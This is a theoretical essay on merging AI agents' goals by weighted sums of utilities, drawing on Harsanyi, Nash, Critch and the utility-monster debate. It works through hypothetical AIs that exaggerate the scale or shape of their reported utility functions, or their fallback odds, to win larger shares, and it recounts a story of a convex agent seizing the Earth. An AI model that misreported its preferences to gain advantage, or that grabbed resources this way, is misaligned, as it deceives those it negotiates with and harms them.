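# Exaggerating preferences to gain weight when objectives are merged by adding utilities

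## How a merger by weighted sum works, and why its units are arbitrary

Agents with different goals who share a world can avoid fighting over it by building a single new agent, giving it everything they own, and having it pursue a blend of what they all wanted. In the simplest version, a weighted-sum merger, each party supplies a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the party prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected number. The new agent multiplies each party's numbers by a fixed weight, adds the results, and does whatever makes the total largest. The mathematics comes from bargaining theory and welfare economics, and writers on artificial intelligence have applied it to superintelligent machines that might meet as rivals. Because the new agent relies on what the parties report about their wants, a party may gain by reporting them falsely.

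Scott Alexander (2018) describes such a merger in *The Hour I First Believed*, a blog essay on superintelligence and theology. Humans have built an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have built one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. A war between them would destroy the loser, divert resources from paperclips and thumbtacks to weapons, and might leave the winner too weak to resist a third party. The AIs may also be able to predict the result, which would make fighting redundant. If both agree that the paperclip AI would win with probability 60%, they rewrite themselves into a child AI that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a "60-40 mix". Alexander calls this a values handshake. In an earlier story, *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), the phrase means that two superintelligences adopt the "vector average" of their value systems,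 which benefits both because most value systems are not exact opposites.

Alexander's reason for merging instead of halving the universe is efficiency. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that the contested space holds 100 star systems. In 50 of them, a system yields 3 units of paperclips or 1 of thumbtacks; in the other 50, it yields 1 of paperclips or 3 of thumbtacks. A treaty that splits each group evenly produces 100 units of each product, unless the two sides then trade. A merged agent puts every system to its better use and produces 150 of each.

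The phrase "60-40 mix" could mean either that 60% of the matter becomes paperclips or that paperclips carry a weight of 0.6 in the child's utility function. These are very different instructions, and how they differ depends on what the numbers in a utility function measure.

### Utility functions and their units

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose choices among gambles meet four conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and its preferences must not run in circles. If it ranks one outcome between two others, it must find that outcome exactly as good as some gamble between those two. Mixing the same third prospect into two gambles, with the same probability, must not change which of them it prefers. Hänni (2023) points out in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*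 that the result concerns only behaviour, so the agent need not have anything like a utility function stored inside it.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show how to construct utilities for a person who likes bananas most, coconuts least, and strawberries in between. Bananas get utility 1 and coconuts get 0. The utility of a strawberry is the probability s at which this person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that gives a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. The utility of a gamble over other fruit follows from the utilities of those fruit. If an apple has utility a, a coin toss between a strawberry and an apple is worth 0.5s + 0.5a, because one can replace each fruit with its equivalent banana-or-coconut gamble and add up the chances of ending with a banana.

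Bananas and coconuts were an arbitrary choice of endpoints. Other endpoints would give other numbers, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the new numbers always equal the old ones multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. So if u is a utility function for someone, 10u + 3 is an equally good one. Take a person for whom a strawberry has utility 0.6:

| Prospect | u | 10u + 3 | u² |
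|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Strawberry | 0.6 | 9 | 0.36 |
| Coin toss between banana and coconut | 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Coconut | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The person takes the strawberry over the coin toss under u and 10u + 3, but takes the coin toss under u². Squaring keeps the fruit in the same order but changes this choice, so u² represents different preferences.

A utility function's scale is the unit in which it is written. Its shape is how utility rises with the quantity of something, whether steadily or with diminishing returns. Nash (1950) notes in *The Bargaining Problem* that if u is a utility function for an individual, then so is au + b for any positive a. Hänni adds the converse, that any two utility functions for the same preferences are related in this way. Preferences therefore fully determine a utility function's shape but do not constrain its scale.

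Adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change what a single agent chooses, but multiplying one party's function can change what a merged agent chooses. Adding 3 to the first party's numbers raises the total equally for every outcome, so the merged agent's choices stay the same. Multiplying them by 10 turns 0.6u + 0.4v into 6u + 0.4v, and an agent maximising that sum behaves as if the original functions had weights of about 0.94 and 0.06. The first party's preferences are the same in both cases, so a weight of 0.6 has no meaning until somebody fixes the units.

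### Harsanyi's theorem

There is still a good argument for adding. The economist John Harsanyi gave it in 1955, in the course of a defence of utilitarian ethics, and it applies to any group that decides as one; Hänni lists alien species that agree to pursue common goals among its uses. Suppose each member of the group meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Suppose the group, treated as a single decision-maker, meets them too. And suppose that whenever every member is indifferent between two gambles, the group is also indifferent. Then the group's utility function must have the form

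U = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + constant,

where U₁ to Uₙ are the members' utility functions and a₁ to aₙ are fixed numbers, the weights.

That last condition is weak enough to permit negative weights. A group that maximised minus the sum of its members' utilities would satisfy it. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, describes how stronger conditions restrict the weights. If the group always accepts a gamble that every member finds at least as good as the alternative, no weight is negative. If it also strictly prefers a gamble that some members like better and none likes less, every weight is positive.

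Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs almost no algebra. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. The group's utility is 1 when both get bananas, 0 when both get coconuts, w when Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and v when Ann gets a coconut and Bob a banana. An apple is worth a to Ann, so giving her one while Bob gets a coconut is worth aw to the group. A strawberry is worth s to Bob, so giving him one while Ann gets a coconut is worth sv to the group.

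In one coin toss, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In a second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Ann has an even chance of the apple either way, and Bob has an even chance of the strawberry. Both are therefore indifferent between the two tosses, so the group must be as well. If x is the group's utility when Ann has the apple and Bob has the strawberry, then half of x equals half of aw + sv. So x = aw + sv, which is the sum of the group's utilities when only Ann gets her fruit and when only Bob gets his.

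The argument does not determine w and v. They record how the group ranks Ann's best outcome against Bob's, and the theorem guarantees only that such numbers exist. Pivato's statement makes the weights unique up to a common factor by requiring that, for each member, there be a pair of gambles that only that member cares about. But this uniqueness holds only once the group's preferences are given and the units of the utility functions are chosen, so it does not help two AIs that are still deciding what their child should prefer. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that because units are arbitrary, one can always rescale the members' functions until every weight equals 1 and the formula is a plain sum. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) reports the same difficulty as one of Amartya Sen's main objections to reading the result as a foundation for utilitarianism: one cannot determine the weights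 independently of the functions they multiply.

Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem relies on comparing one person's well-being with another's. John Broome held that it presupposes such comparisons, and Richard Jeffrey held that it yields them. Nebel (2022), in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, rejects both views and treats the weights as constants that carry units, as an exchange rate does. That seems the right way to think about a merger. Two AIs don't need to know whether a paperclip matters more than a thumbtack in some absolute sense, only to agree on an exchange rate between their utilities. But they can't apply that rate without knowing the units of each AI's utilities, and each AI reports its own.

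### The frontier, and a 60 to 40 bargain that goes wrong

*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) describes a two-party bargaining problem as a set of points in the plane and one special point. Each point in the set is an agreement the two parties could reach, with the first party's utility on the horizontal axis and the second party's on the vertical axis. The points fill a solid region with no dents in its edge, because the parties can always toss a coin between two agreements and so reach any point on the line between them. The upper right-hand edge of the region is the Pareto frontier, where neither party can gain unless the other loses. The special point is the disagreement point, which lies inside the region and marks what each party would get with no merger. Both parties benefit only from agreements above it and to its right.

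On this graph, maximising a weighted sum means sliding a straight ruler, tilted according to the weights, outward until it is about to leave the region. The last dot it touches is the merged agent's choice. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves that a plan is on the frontier exactly when it maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights. This is a strong reason for merging parties to want a weighted sum, since any other kind of merged agent could leave both with less than they might have had. But the result gives little guidance on which weights to use, and Critch observes that even ignoring one party altogether is on the frontier. The parties can negotiate the weights directly, or they can first choose a dot by some other rule, such as maximising the product of their gains over the disagreement point, and then work out which weights lead to it.

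Now let the two AIs contest a single divisible resource, of which there is one unit in all. The first gets x and the second 1 − x, and each has utility equal to the amount it gets. War would destroy a tenth of the resource and leave the winner with the rest, so with odds of 60 to 40 the disagreement point is 0.54 for the first and 0.36 for the second. They agree on weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the child maximises

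0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x.

The weighted sum increases with the first AI's share, so the child sets x = 1. The second AI gets nothing, although it could have expected 0.36 from a war.

No choice of weights makes the child prefer to divide the resource. If the first party's weight is 0.51, it still gets everything, and if it is 0.49, the second party does. At exactly 0.5, every division gives the same total, so the child has no reason to choose one over another. Even then, if the resource were 1% easier to turn into thumbtacks, the child would make only thumbtacks. On the graph, the frontier is a straight line from one axis to the other, so a ruler laid against it touches it either at one end or along its whole length.

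With diminishing returns, the frontier curves outward, and the weighted sum can be largest at a point in the middle, where both parties get some of the resource. If each party's utility is the square root of its amount, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the first party 9/13 of the resource, about 69%. With logarithmic utilities, the same weights give it exactly 60%. In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between two people who each assign 0 to no cake, 20 to half and 30 to the whole. Any weight between one third and two thirds, including 0.6, then leads to equal halves. The share a party receives therefore depends on the shapes of both utility functions as well as on the weights.

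All these sums also assume that the parties agree about probabilities. Critch proves that when they disagree, fixed weights can leave at least one party worse off than it need be, and that the merged agent must instead shift weight over time toward whichever party's beliefs better predict what it observes. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure of green. Each expects a utility of 27 from a bet that gives the whole cake to whoever is right, compared with 20 from cutting it in half.

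### Drawing the weights by lottery

Contributors to the online forum LessWrong proposed a fix for flat frontiers. The parties bargain over a probability distribution of weights, draw one set of weights from it, and build the child with those. In the example, the paperclip AI gets the larger weight with probability 0.6 and the thumbtack AI with probability 0.4. The AI with the larger weight takes the whole resource. Their expected shares are therefore 0.6 and 0.4, better than the 0.54 and 0.36 they expect from war. A party whose utility is linear in the resource loses nothing by gambling, since a 40% chance of everything is worth as much to it as 40% for certain.

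The winner's weight can be as low as 0.51, because the draw only has to break a tie. Keeping the weights nearly equal matters when the parties also have other things to divide. In the example of the 100 star systems, a child with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 still puts each system to its better use and makes 150 units of each product, whichever side wins the draw.

Nash had already allowed for bargains of this kind, remarking that a fair agreement might use "a probability method to decide who is to gain in the end". But an agent that maximises expected utility never prefers a coin toss between two outcomes to the better of the two, so the child's own values cannot favour the toss. The toss has to happen before the child's weights are set, a step that Harsanyi's theorem does not describe. The loser, which now expects nothing from the contested resource, would rather go back to war, which is worth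 0.54 to the paperclip AI and 0.36 to the thumbtack AI. The scheme therefore works only if both parties have irrevocably given up their resources before they learn the result. Critch suggests instead altering the parties' utility functions very slightly, which would lose very little utility and would make the frontier curve, so that a single set of weights can select a point in the middle.

Parties with varied resources and complicated wants will probably face a curved frontier most of the time, and then one fixed set of weights is enough. A perfectly flat frontier is a limiting case, but two AIs would face one if each had utility linear in the amount of the same matter it received.

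### What a party reports

Each party brings to the merger a utility function and an account of what it would get without a deal. Nash assumed that each bargainer has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other", and Alexander's AIs know and agree on the odds of war. If the parties lack that knowledge and can't read each other's source code, the child has to rely on what they report. Critch noted, but left open, the problem that a party may overstate its fallback to win a higher weight, or misstate its beliefs to make the machine's decisions look more important to it than they are.

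A party that multiplies all its utilities by ten says nothing untrue about its preferences, since both sets of numbers describe the same choices, and no gamble could show the new numbers to be wrong. But a party that misreports the shape of its utility function implies false predictions about its choices. Suppose an AI with square-root utility claims that its utility is linear. The claim implies that it would prefer an even chance of the whole resource to 30% of it for certain. It would actually take the 30%, and a rival who saw this would know that the report was false.

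The disagreement point describes what would happen without a merger, and the evidence for it comes from fleets, factories and the likely course of a war. If the thumbtack AI persuades its rival that it would win a war 50% of the time instead of 40%, and the draw follows the odds of war, its expected share rises from 0.4 to 0.5 without any change to its utility function.

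## Claiming larger stakes, and the utility monster

The simplest way to exaggerate is to multiply one's whole utility function by some number k greater than 1, which amounts to a claim that everything in dispute matters k times as much. Take two AIs that divide one unit of a resource through a merger with equal weights. Each has true utility equal to the square root of its share. The second AI reports this honestly, while the first reports k√x instead of √x. The child then maximises

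k√x + √(1 − x).

The sum is largest when a little more of the resource would add the same amount to either term, which happens when k/√x = 1/√(1 − x). Squaring and rearranging gives the first AI a share of

x = k²/(1 + k²).

| k | Exaggerator's share | Exaggerator's true utility | Rival's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.32 |
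| 10 | 99% | 0.995 | 0.10 |

By just doubling the utilities it reports, the first AI gets nearly two thirds of the extra utility it could ever gain by exaggerating. The rival loses more than the first AI gains, at least when both are measured in the original units.

The share a party gets by multiplying its utility function by k depends on how quickly returns diminish. With two parties and logarithmic utilities, the share is k/(1 + k), so doubling gets 67% and multiplying by 10 gets 91%. With linear utilities, even k = 1.01 gets everything. The share also depends on the number of parties. In a merger of a hundred AIs with square-root utilities, one that multiplies its function by 10 gets about half of the resource, and the other 99 split the rest.

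Agreeing on weights beforehand doesn't help, because multiplying a party's reported utilities has the same effect as multiplying its weight. A party with a weight of 0.4 against 0.6 gets 31% if both report honestly. If it multiplies its utilities by 1.5, it gets half, and if it multiplies them by 3, it gets 80%. The outcome stays on the Pareto frontier however large the multiplier is, because the exaggeration only changes the effective weights.

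Exaggeration sometimes has no effect until it passes a threshold. In the earlier example of 100 star systems, each system yields three times as much of one product as of the other. If the paperclip AI multiplies its utility function by less than 3, the child still uses each system for the product it yields more of. Above 3, the child uses every system for paperclips, making 200 units and no thumbtacks.

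A rival with a decent fallback can limit its losses by refusing to merge. Suppose the two AIs in the square-root example would have even odds in a war that destroys a tenth of the resource. War then gives each an expected utility of about 0.47, the same as a certain 22.5% of the resource. A rival that can work out how the child will divide the resource will refuse any merger that leaves it less than that, so the first AI can't usefully raise k above about 1.86, which still gets it 77.5%. But the rival can work this out only if it knows how much there is to divide and what the child will do with it. If both sides know that, they could negotiate the division directly and then derive the weights from it. The choice of utility units would then not affect the result, as under the Nash product.

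### Why no choice exposes the lie

If the rival asks the first AI to prove its stakes, the AI's choices between gambles won't help, because k multiplies both sides of every comparison and cancels. Whether its utility function is √x or 10√x, the AI is indifferent between getting a quarter of the resource for certain and a 50% chance of getting all of it.

Large sacrifices fail as evidence for the same reason, though they look more convincing. If the AI gives up ten star systems to keep one that it especially wants, observers learn that it values the one above the ten, but not how much any of the eleven matters compared with the thumbtack AI's losses. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper on the moral claims that future AI systems might have, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) make the general point that the strength of a preference can be defined only in relation to the same agent's other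 preferences. People get around this by assuming that others are built much like them, so that a scream means roughly the same thing from anyone, but two AIs of alien design can't assume this about each other.

An inflated report is strictly a lie only if the parties have agreed on a unit. If they have agreed that the whole resource counts as 1, for example, anyone can see that a report of 10 breaks the agreement. Without an agreed unit, the report is a demand for more weight, though it looks like a description of preferences.

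### The race, and what a cap does to it

If the rival multiplies its own function by j, the first AI's share becomes k²/(k² + j²), which depends only on the ratio of the two multipliers. When both report 10, they are back to half each. Either could then get 99% by moving to 100, and the other could restore the even split by doing the same. Each can always do better by reporting a larger number, so the escalation has no stopping point. Reporting honestly isn't safe either, since an honest AI whose rival reports 10 keeps 1% of the resource.

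Capping the multiplier k, at 10 for instance, would end the race but also remove any use the reports might have had. A larger k gets a larger share whatever the rival reports, so both parties would report 10 and each would get half. A cap of a million would lead to the same division. If one party's stakes really were larger, by some standard that both accepted, nobody, including the child, could tell from two identical reports.

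Requiring every reported utility to lie between 0 and 10 has a similar effect. Each party stretches its function until its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 10, so all parties end up on the same scale.

Voting theorists have found much the same in elections. Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, study rules under which each voter awards points to the candidates and the highest total wins. They call a ballot extremal if it is neither equivalent to abstaining nor a mixture of other available ballots, and show that two rules are strategically equivalent in large elections if their extremal ballots are the same up to a change of scale. In such elections, grading candidates from 0 to 10 is therefore strategically equivalent to grading them 0 or 1. A grade of 5 is an even mixture of 0 and 10, and voters trying to influence the result use the ends of the range.

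The result weakens when there are few voters. In *Overstating*, an earlier version of the paper, voters in small electorates don't necessarily overstate, although offering them more grades still makes little difference to who can win. Two merging AIs are a very small electorate, but they are dividing something continuous. In the square-root example, every increase in k gives an AI a larger share, so both have reason to raise k to the cap.

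### Beings that really would gain more

In moral philosophy, a large k might be true. Utilitarianism is the view that one ought to maximise total welfare, meaning how well things go for everyone affected, and some beings might get far more welfare than others from the same resources. Philosophers call such a being a utility monster. The name is misleading because it also suggests a being that merely claims to benefit more, or an agent such as a paperclip maximiser, whose utility function represents its preferences and may have nothing to do with welfare. An objection to utilitarianism that works for one of these three cases often fails for the others.

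The name "utility monster" comes from Robert Nozick's discussion of how people may treat animals in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from the 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Utility monsters "get enormously greater gains in utility from any sacrifice of others" than the others lose, so utilitarianism seems to require that everyone go into "the monster's maw". Nozick was examining a mixed position, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", on which one may sacrifice an animal for a greater total benefit but may not sacrifice a person for anyone else's. He then applies the example to humans. If people always gain enough from each sacrifice of an animal to outweigh its loss, they are "utility devourers", and even the mixed position subordinates animals too much.

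Under the square-root formula, a utility monster that gets k times as much welfare as anyone else from a given amount would receive a share of k²/(k² + N) in a world with N other people. To get 99% of the total in a world with 8 billion other people, it would need a k of about 890,000.

Derek Parfit thought the utility monster example failed because we can't imagine such a being's life even dimly. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asks readers to picture billions of people on starvation rations, whose misery could be relieved with a small fraction of the monster's resources. For total welfare to be highest when the monster keeps everything, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as that of anyone we know. Parfit calls such a being "a deep impossibility", so our reaction to it is weak evidence against any moral theory. He did accept another kind of monster, an enormous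 population of lives barely worth living, whose total welfare comes from their number.

According to a 2024 argument, Parfit was looking at the wrong quantity. A utilitarian division depends on how much welfare each extra unit of resource adds, not on the level of welfare a being reaches. Subtracting a large constant from the monster's welfare could make it worse off than everyone else, but its share would stay the same. A being can also gain more from extra resources by living longer, without any extraordinary capacity for joy. If a person lives K times the normal span and spreads resources evenly over it, each year gets only 1/K as much as it would if the same resources covered a normal life, and extra resources do more good when each year has little. Maximising total welfare therefore requires giving the long-lived person K times as much as an ordinary one.

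A single Methuselah who lived twelve times as long as other people would get twelve times the ordinary share, but this would barely reduce anyone else's share in a population of billions. A large group of long-lived people would have a greater effect. If half the population lives K times as long as the other half, each short-lived person gets 2/(1 + K) of an equal share. In the argument's terms, the long-lived half becomes a collective utility monster once that fraction is small enough. If Australians are divided at the median age of death, the longer-lived half lives about 40% longer, which leaves the others with 83% of an equal share. The longer-lived half would have to live 19 times as long to reduce that to a tenth.

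The point about levels is right, and it weakens Parfit's reply. But the long-lived are unconvincing as utility monsters, because nobody in the example gets more per year of life than anyone else, and a rule that gave the same lifetime total to a person of 30 and a person of 600 would seem stranger. Nozick's objection would still apply even at 83%, because it is to taking from some people on the ground that others benefit more, whatever the amount.

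Chappell (2021), in *Negative Utility Monsters*, first separates the objections that the monster combines. Some people object to any morality that demands great sacrifices, and some object to violating people's rights for the benefit of others. Both objections also arise when the beneficiaries are many ordinary strangers. The objection specific to the monster is that it seems absurd for one individual's interests to outweigh everyone else's combined.

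To test whether that is absurd, Chappell alters the case. A single life can plausibly go only so well. Fifty more good years guaranteed seem better than a coin toss between a hundred and immediate death, which suggests that a hundred good years are less than twice as valuable as fifty. Suffering seems to have no such limit. So Chappell imagines a being that lives for an immensely long time, can't die, and is in agony at every moment. Unowned resources could spare either a human a week of mild suffering or this being a year of torture. Giving all of them to the being now seems right, even though one individual's interests outweigh everyone else's.

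The verdict is harder to accept if people already own the resources and would die without them. Chappell grants this but still thinks the utilitarian answer is defensible, and suspects its critics of favouring whoever starts out well off. Chappell suggests two possible reasons why Nozick's original seemed so damning. Readers may be unable to imagine unlimited happiness, so they picture a being only somewhat happier than they are and rightly refuse to feed it. Or they may share the prioritarian view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, which favours the tormented being and counts against the blissful one.

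Chappell also considers a case that might count against this. One being is at −220 and nine others are at −200, and each of ten units of resource can relieve either 2 points of the first being's suffering or 1 point of anyone else's. Giving the first being all ten units brings everyone to −200. Some people would rather give each being one unit, which leaves the worst off at −218 and the others at −199, although this relieves only 11 points of suffering instead of 20. Chappell replies that equal treatment is fair only between those with equal needs. That seems right, and the case is far less disturbing than the original anyway. But it follows that an agent who wanted resources from a sympathetic judge would do better to claim that it was suffering greatly than that the resources would make it extremely happy.

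### Digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom argue that beings of this kind may become practical. They prefer the term super-beneficiary, meaning a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and list nine ways conscious software could qualify. Some rely on ordinary engineering. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Fast hardware might fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Others are more speculative, such as pleasures as intense as the worst pains. There was little selection pressure for humans to evolve such pleasures, they suggest, because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal or mating matters as much to its reproduction.

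If this is right, Parfit's reply is weaker than it once seemed. Nobody needs to imagine a life a million times better than the best human life if a machine can provide a million good years on a small budget. Shulman and Bostrom accept that simple utilitarianism would then imply that humanity should hand over everything and perish, unless humans were still useful. They add that people who reject utilitarianism face a milder form of the problem. A government that paid an equal basic income to humans and to rapidly copied digital minds would soon have to pay each of them less than a human needs to live.

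*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* mixes two kinds of case. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper defines super-beneficiaries as individuals who benefit more than any human, but then counts the ease of making many copies as a way of producing them. A billion digital minds with ordinary welfare may together outweigh humanity, but none of them is a utility monster, so the objection that one individual should not outweigh everybody doesn't apply to them. Objections about rights and excessive sacrifice still apply.

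Shulman and Bostrom's own proposal is a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. To a utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. To humans, it may be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because advanced technology would make even 0.01% an enormous fortune. Neither side loses much, because human wants level off while the digital minds keep benefiting from more resources. A strict utilitarian would still need a further reason to give up the last 0.01%, such as doubt about the theory or a wish to avoid conflict.

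### Beings that only say so

Utilitarianism tells people to maximise actual welfare, not reported welfare, so a being that falsely reports enormous welfare has no special claim under it. Such a being can, however, exploit a procedure that takes reports at face value. The economist Abba Lerner had already given a utilitarian argument for ignoring differences that nobody can measure, which Friedman (1947) reconstructs in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*. If each increase in a person's share adds less welfare than the last, and nobody knows who has the greater capacity for satisfaction, then giving a larger share to the wrong person would lose more welfare than giving it to the right person would gain. An equal division therefore has the highest expected welfare.

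The square-root example supports this. Suppose one of two people gets three times as much welfare as the other from the same share, and nobody knows which. A 90–10 split yields total welfare of 3.16 if it favours the person who gains more and 1.90 if it favours the other, or 2.53 on average. An equal split always yields 2.83. A cap on reports also leads to equal shares, since two parties who have both exaggerated to the maximum have revealed nothing about their capacities. Equal shares also remove the motive to exaggerate, but they produce about a tenth less welfare than a perfectly informed judge could.

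Friedman did not think this rescued utilitarianism. He argued that one can hardly hold that people's capacity for satisfaction matters only while it is impossible to measure. Suppose someone could measure it and found a hundred Americans who were such efficient "pleasure machines" that maximising the total would require giving each an income ten thousand times that of the next most efficient person. Friedman asked whether Lerner would accept that result. With square-root returns, a k of only 100 would produce it. Friedman credits the argument to Henry Simons, who published it in 1938, well before Nozick named the utility monster. Lerner's reasoning is a sound answer to unverifiable claims, but it no longer applies once someone can verify them. The utilitarian then faces Nozick's monster again and has to answer as Parfit or Chappell does.

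### Agents whose utility function measures preference

An AI that maximises paperclips may feel nothing. Shulman and Bostrom point out that one can ascribe preferences to a machine from its behaviour, without settling whether it is conscious, and that engineers could give it preferences as trivial as wanting at least fourteen stars to exist. A utilitarian who identifies welfare with pleasure and the absence of pain can dismiss an unfeeling paperclip maximiser, because it has no welfare to add whether it multiplies its utility function by 10 or by a million.

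Utilitarians who identify welfare with satisfied preferences have a harder time, because they must compare the strength of different agents' preferences and can't do so from choices alone. Nozick's objection assumes that the monster gains more than the others lose. If we know only two agents' preferences over gambles, there is no such fact about them until somebody chooses an exchange rate. The objection here is therefore that the theory is incomplete, not that it ranks outcomes monstrously. The usual answer is to add a rule for comparison, but Shulman and Bostrom find fault with the available ones. Rules that give every agent an equal say might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. They also ignore the emotional signs by which people judge how badly someone wants something, and they give agents with strong alternatives no more weight than agents with none, which the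 agents with strong alternatives may refuse to accept.

One could instead set the weights by bargaining power. Shulman and Bostrom warn that this comes "perilously close" to saying that might makes right, and that it gives no guidance to anyone who wants to help the weak. That is a serious defect in a moral theory, but it matters less to the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, which are merging only because each expects to do worse in a war.

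## Claiming a linear or unbounded appetite for resources

An AI that scales up its reported utility function makes every unit of a resource look more valuable, including the first. It can instead misreport the function's shape, giving the true value of the first unit but exaggerating the value of later ones by claiming that its returns diminish more slowly than they do, or not at all.

Suppose two AIs divide 10 units of a resource through a merger with equal weights. Each AI's true utility from x units is ln(1 + x), so its marginal utility, the rate at which more of the resource adds utility, is 1/(1 + x). This rate falls from 1 at zero units to 1/2 at one unit and 1/10 at nine. If both AIs report honestly, each gets 5 units.

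Now suppose one of them claims that its utility is y, the number of units it receives. Its claimed marginal utility also starts at 1 but never falls. The child maximises ln(1 + x) + y. Any units it gave the honest AI would add less to the first term than they took from the second, so the liar gets all 10 units. The liar's true utility rises from 1.79 to 2.40, and the honest AI's falls from 1.79 to 0.

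A larger weight gives the honest AI some protection. With a weight of 3 against 1, it would get 8 of the 10 units if both sides told the truth. If the other side claims linear utility, the child gives the honest AI resources only until its weighted marginal utility, 3/(1 + x), falls to 1, which happens at 2 units. The liar gets the other 8, instead of the 2 it would have received by telling the truth.

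The liar can gain even if it admits that its returns diminish. Suppose the weights are equal again and it reports 2√(1 + y) − 2. This function also has a marginal utility of 1 at the start, but its returns diminish more slowly than the liar's true returns. The liar still gets 8 of the 10 units.

### Why slowly diminishing returns win

A child that maximises a weighted sum gives each bit of the resource to whichever party's weighted marginal utility is highest at that moment. It finishes when these are equal for everyone who has received anything:

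w₁u₁′(x₁) = w₂u₂′(x₂) = … = λ,

where u′ is marginal utility and λ is the common level. A party whose very first unit adds less than λ gets nothing.

A party with linear utility fixes λ because its marginal utility is constant. Everybody else receives resources until their weighted marginal utility has dropped to λ, and the linear party gets the rest. In the example with a weight of 3, the honest AI gets 2 units whether the total is 10 or 1,000. If both sides had told the truth, it would have received about 750 of the 1,000, and the amount it loses to the lie grows with the total.

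An AI that has y units and claims linear utility overstates its marginal utility by a factor of 1 + y, as if it had chosen a multiplier that grows with its share. With a constant multiplier, it would have to multiply its utilities by 1,001 to take all 1,000 units from an equally weighted rival. A rule that fixed the value of the first unit would prevent that multiplication but not the linear claim.

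If the rival already claims linear utility, an AI can outdo it by claiming increasing returns. Suppose the AI reports y + 0.01y², which also starts at a rate of 1 per unit. With equal weights, the sum is 10 + 0.01y², which is largest when the AI gets everything. The rival could respond by claiming a steeper curve, so parties can compete to exaggerate the shape of their utility functions much as they do the scale.

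*All About Concave and Convex Agents* (Yass, 2024) illustrates how extreme an appetite for resources could become. A concave agent has diminishing returns and avoids risk, while a convex agent has increasing returns and seeks it. In one story, a convex agent whose utility doubles with every extra unit has taken over the whole Earth except for one house, whose owner has a bomb that would destroy the accessible universe. The agent attacks anyway, at odds of one in eighty billion, because it values a slightly larger hoard so much more than the one it has. Yass concludes that concave agents are easier to make plans with and more willing to share. Under a weighted sum, that willingness works against them, because the party whose returns diminish soonest gets the least.

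### When both sides claim linear utility

If both AIs multiply their utilities by 10, they return to an even split and neither loses anything. But both lose if they tell the same lie about the shape of their utility functions. Suppose both claim linear utility with equal weights, and a fair draw breaks the tie by giving one of them all 10 units. Each AI then has a 50% chance of a true utility of 2.40, for an expected utility of 1.20. Each cell in the table gives the AI's true expected utility, then its rival's.

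| | Rival reports honestly | Rival claims linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| AI reports honestly | 1.79, 1.79 | 0, 2.40 |
| AI claims linear utility | 2.40, 0 | 1.20, 1.20 |

The two AIs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by lying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both lie than if both are honest. A lottery over weights does no harm to parties whose utility really is linear, but it reduces these two AIs' utility by about a third because they are more risk-averse than they claimed.

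### A satiable party beside an unbounded one

The function ln(1 + x) rises slowly without an upper limit, but the utility from some wants is bounded. Suppose an AI with utility 1 − e⁻ˣ, which approaches 1 but never reaches it, merges with an AI whose utility really is linear and unbounded. If the linear AI has a weight of 1 and the satiable AI has a weight of w, the satiable AI gets ln w units, if that many are available, and its utility is 1 − 1/w.

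| Weight of the satiable AI | Units it gets | Share of its maximum utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% |

These amounts are the same whether there are 10 units to divide or 10 billion. At a weight of 100, the merger works well for both sides. Out of 1,000 units, the linear AI gets 995.4 and the satiable AI gets the other 4.6, which nearly satisfies it. At a weight of 1, the satiable AI gets nothing, even though a few units would have satisfied it.

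The weight also determines how tempting it is for the satiable AI to lie. If it has a weight of 100 and claims linear utility, it takes all 1,000 units, which raises its true utility by only 1% of the maximum and costs the other side everything. With a weight only just above 1, the same lie takes it from almost nothing to almost everything. A satiable party with a decent weight therefore has little reason to pretend, at least while the child faces no risks. (It may have reason to exaggerate in the opposite direction, by claiming to be satisfied sooner than it is, if the merger puts all utilities on a common scale.)

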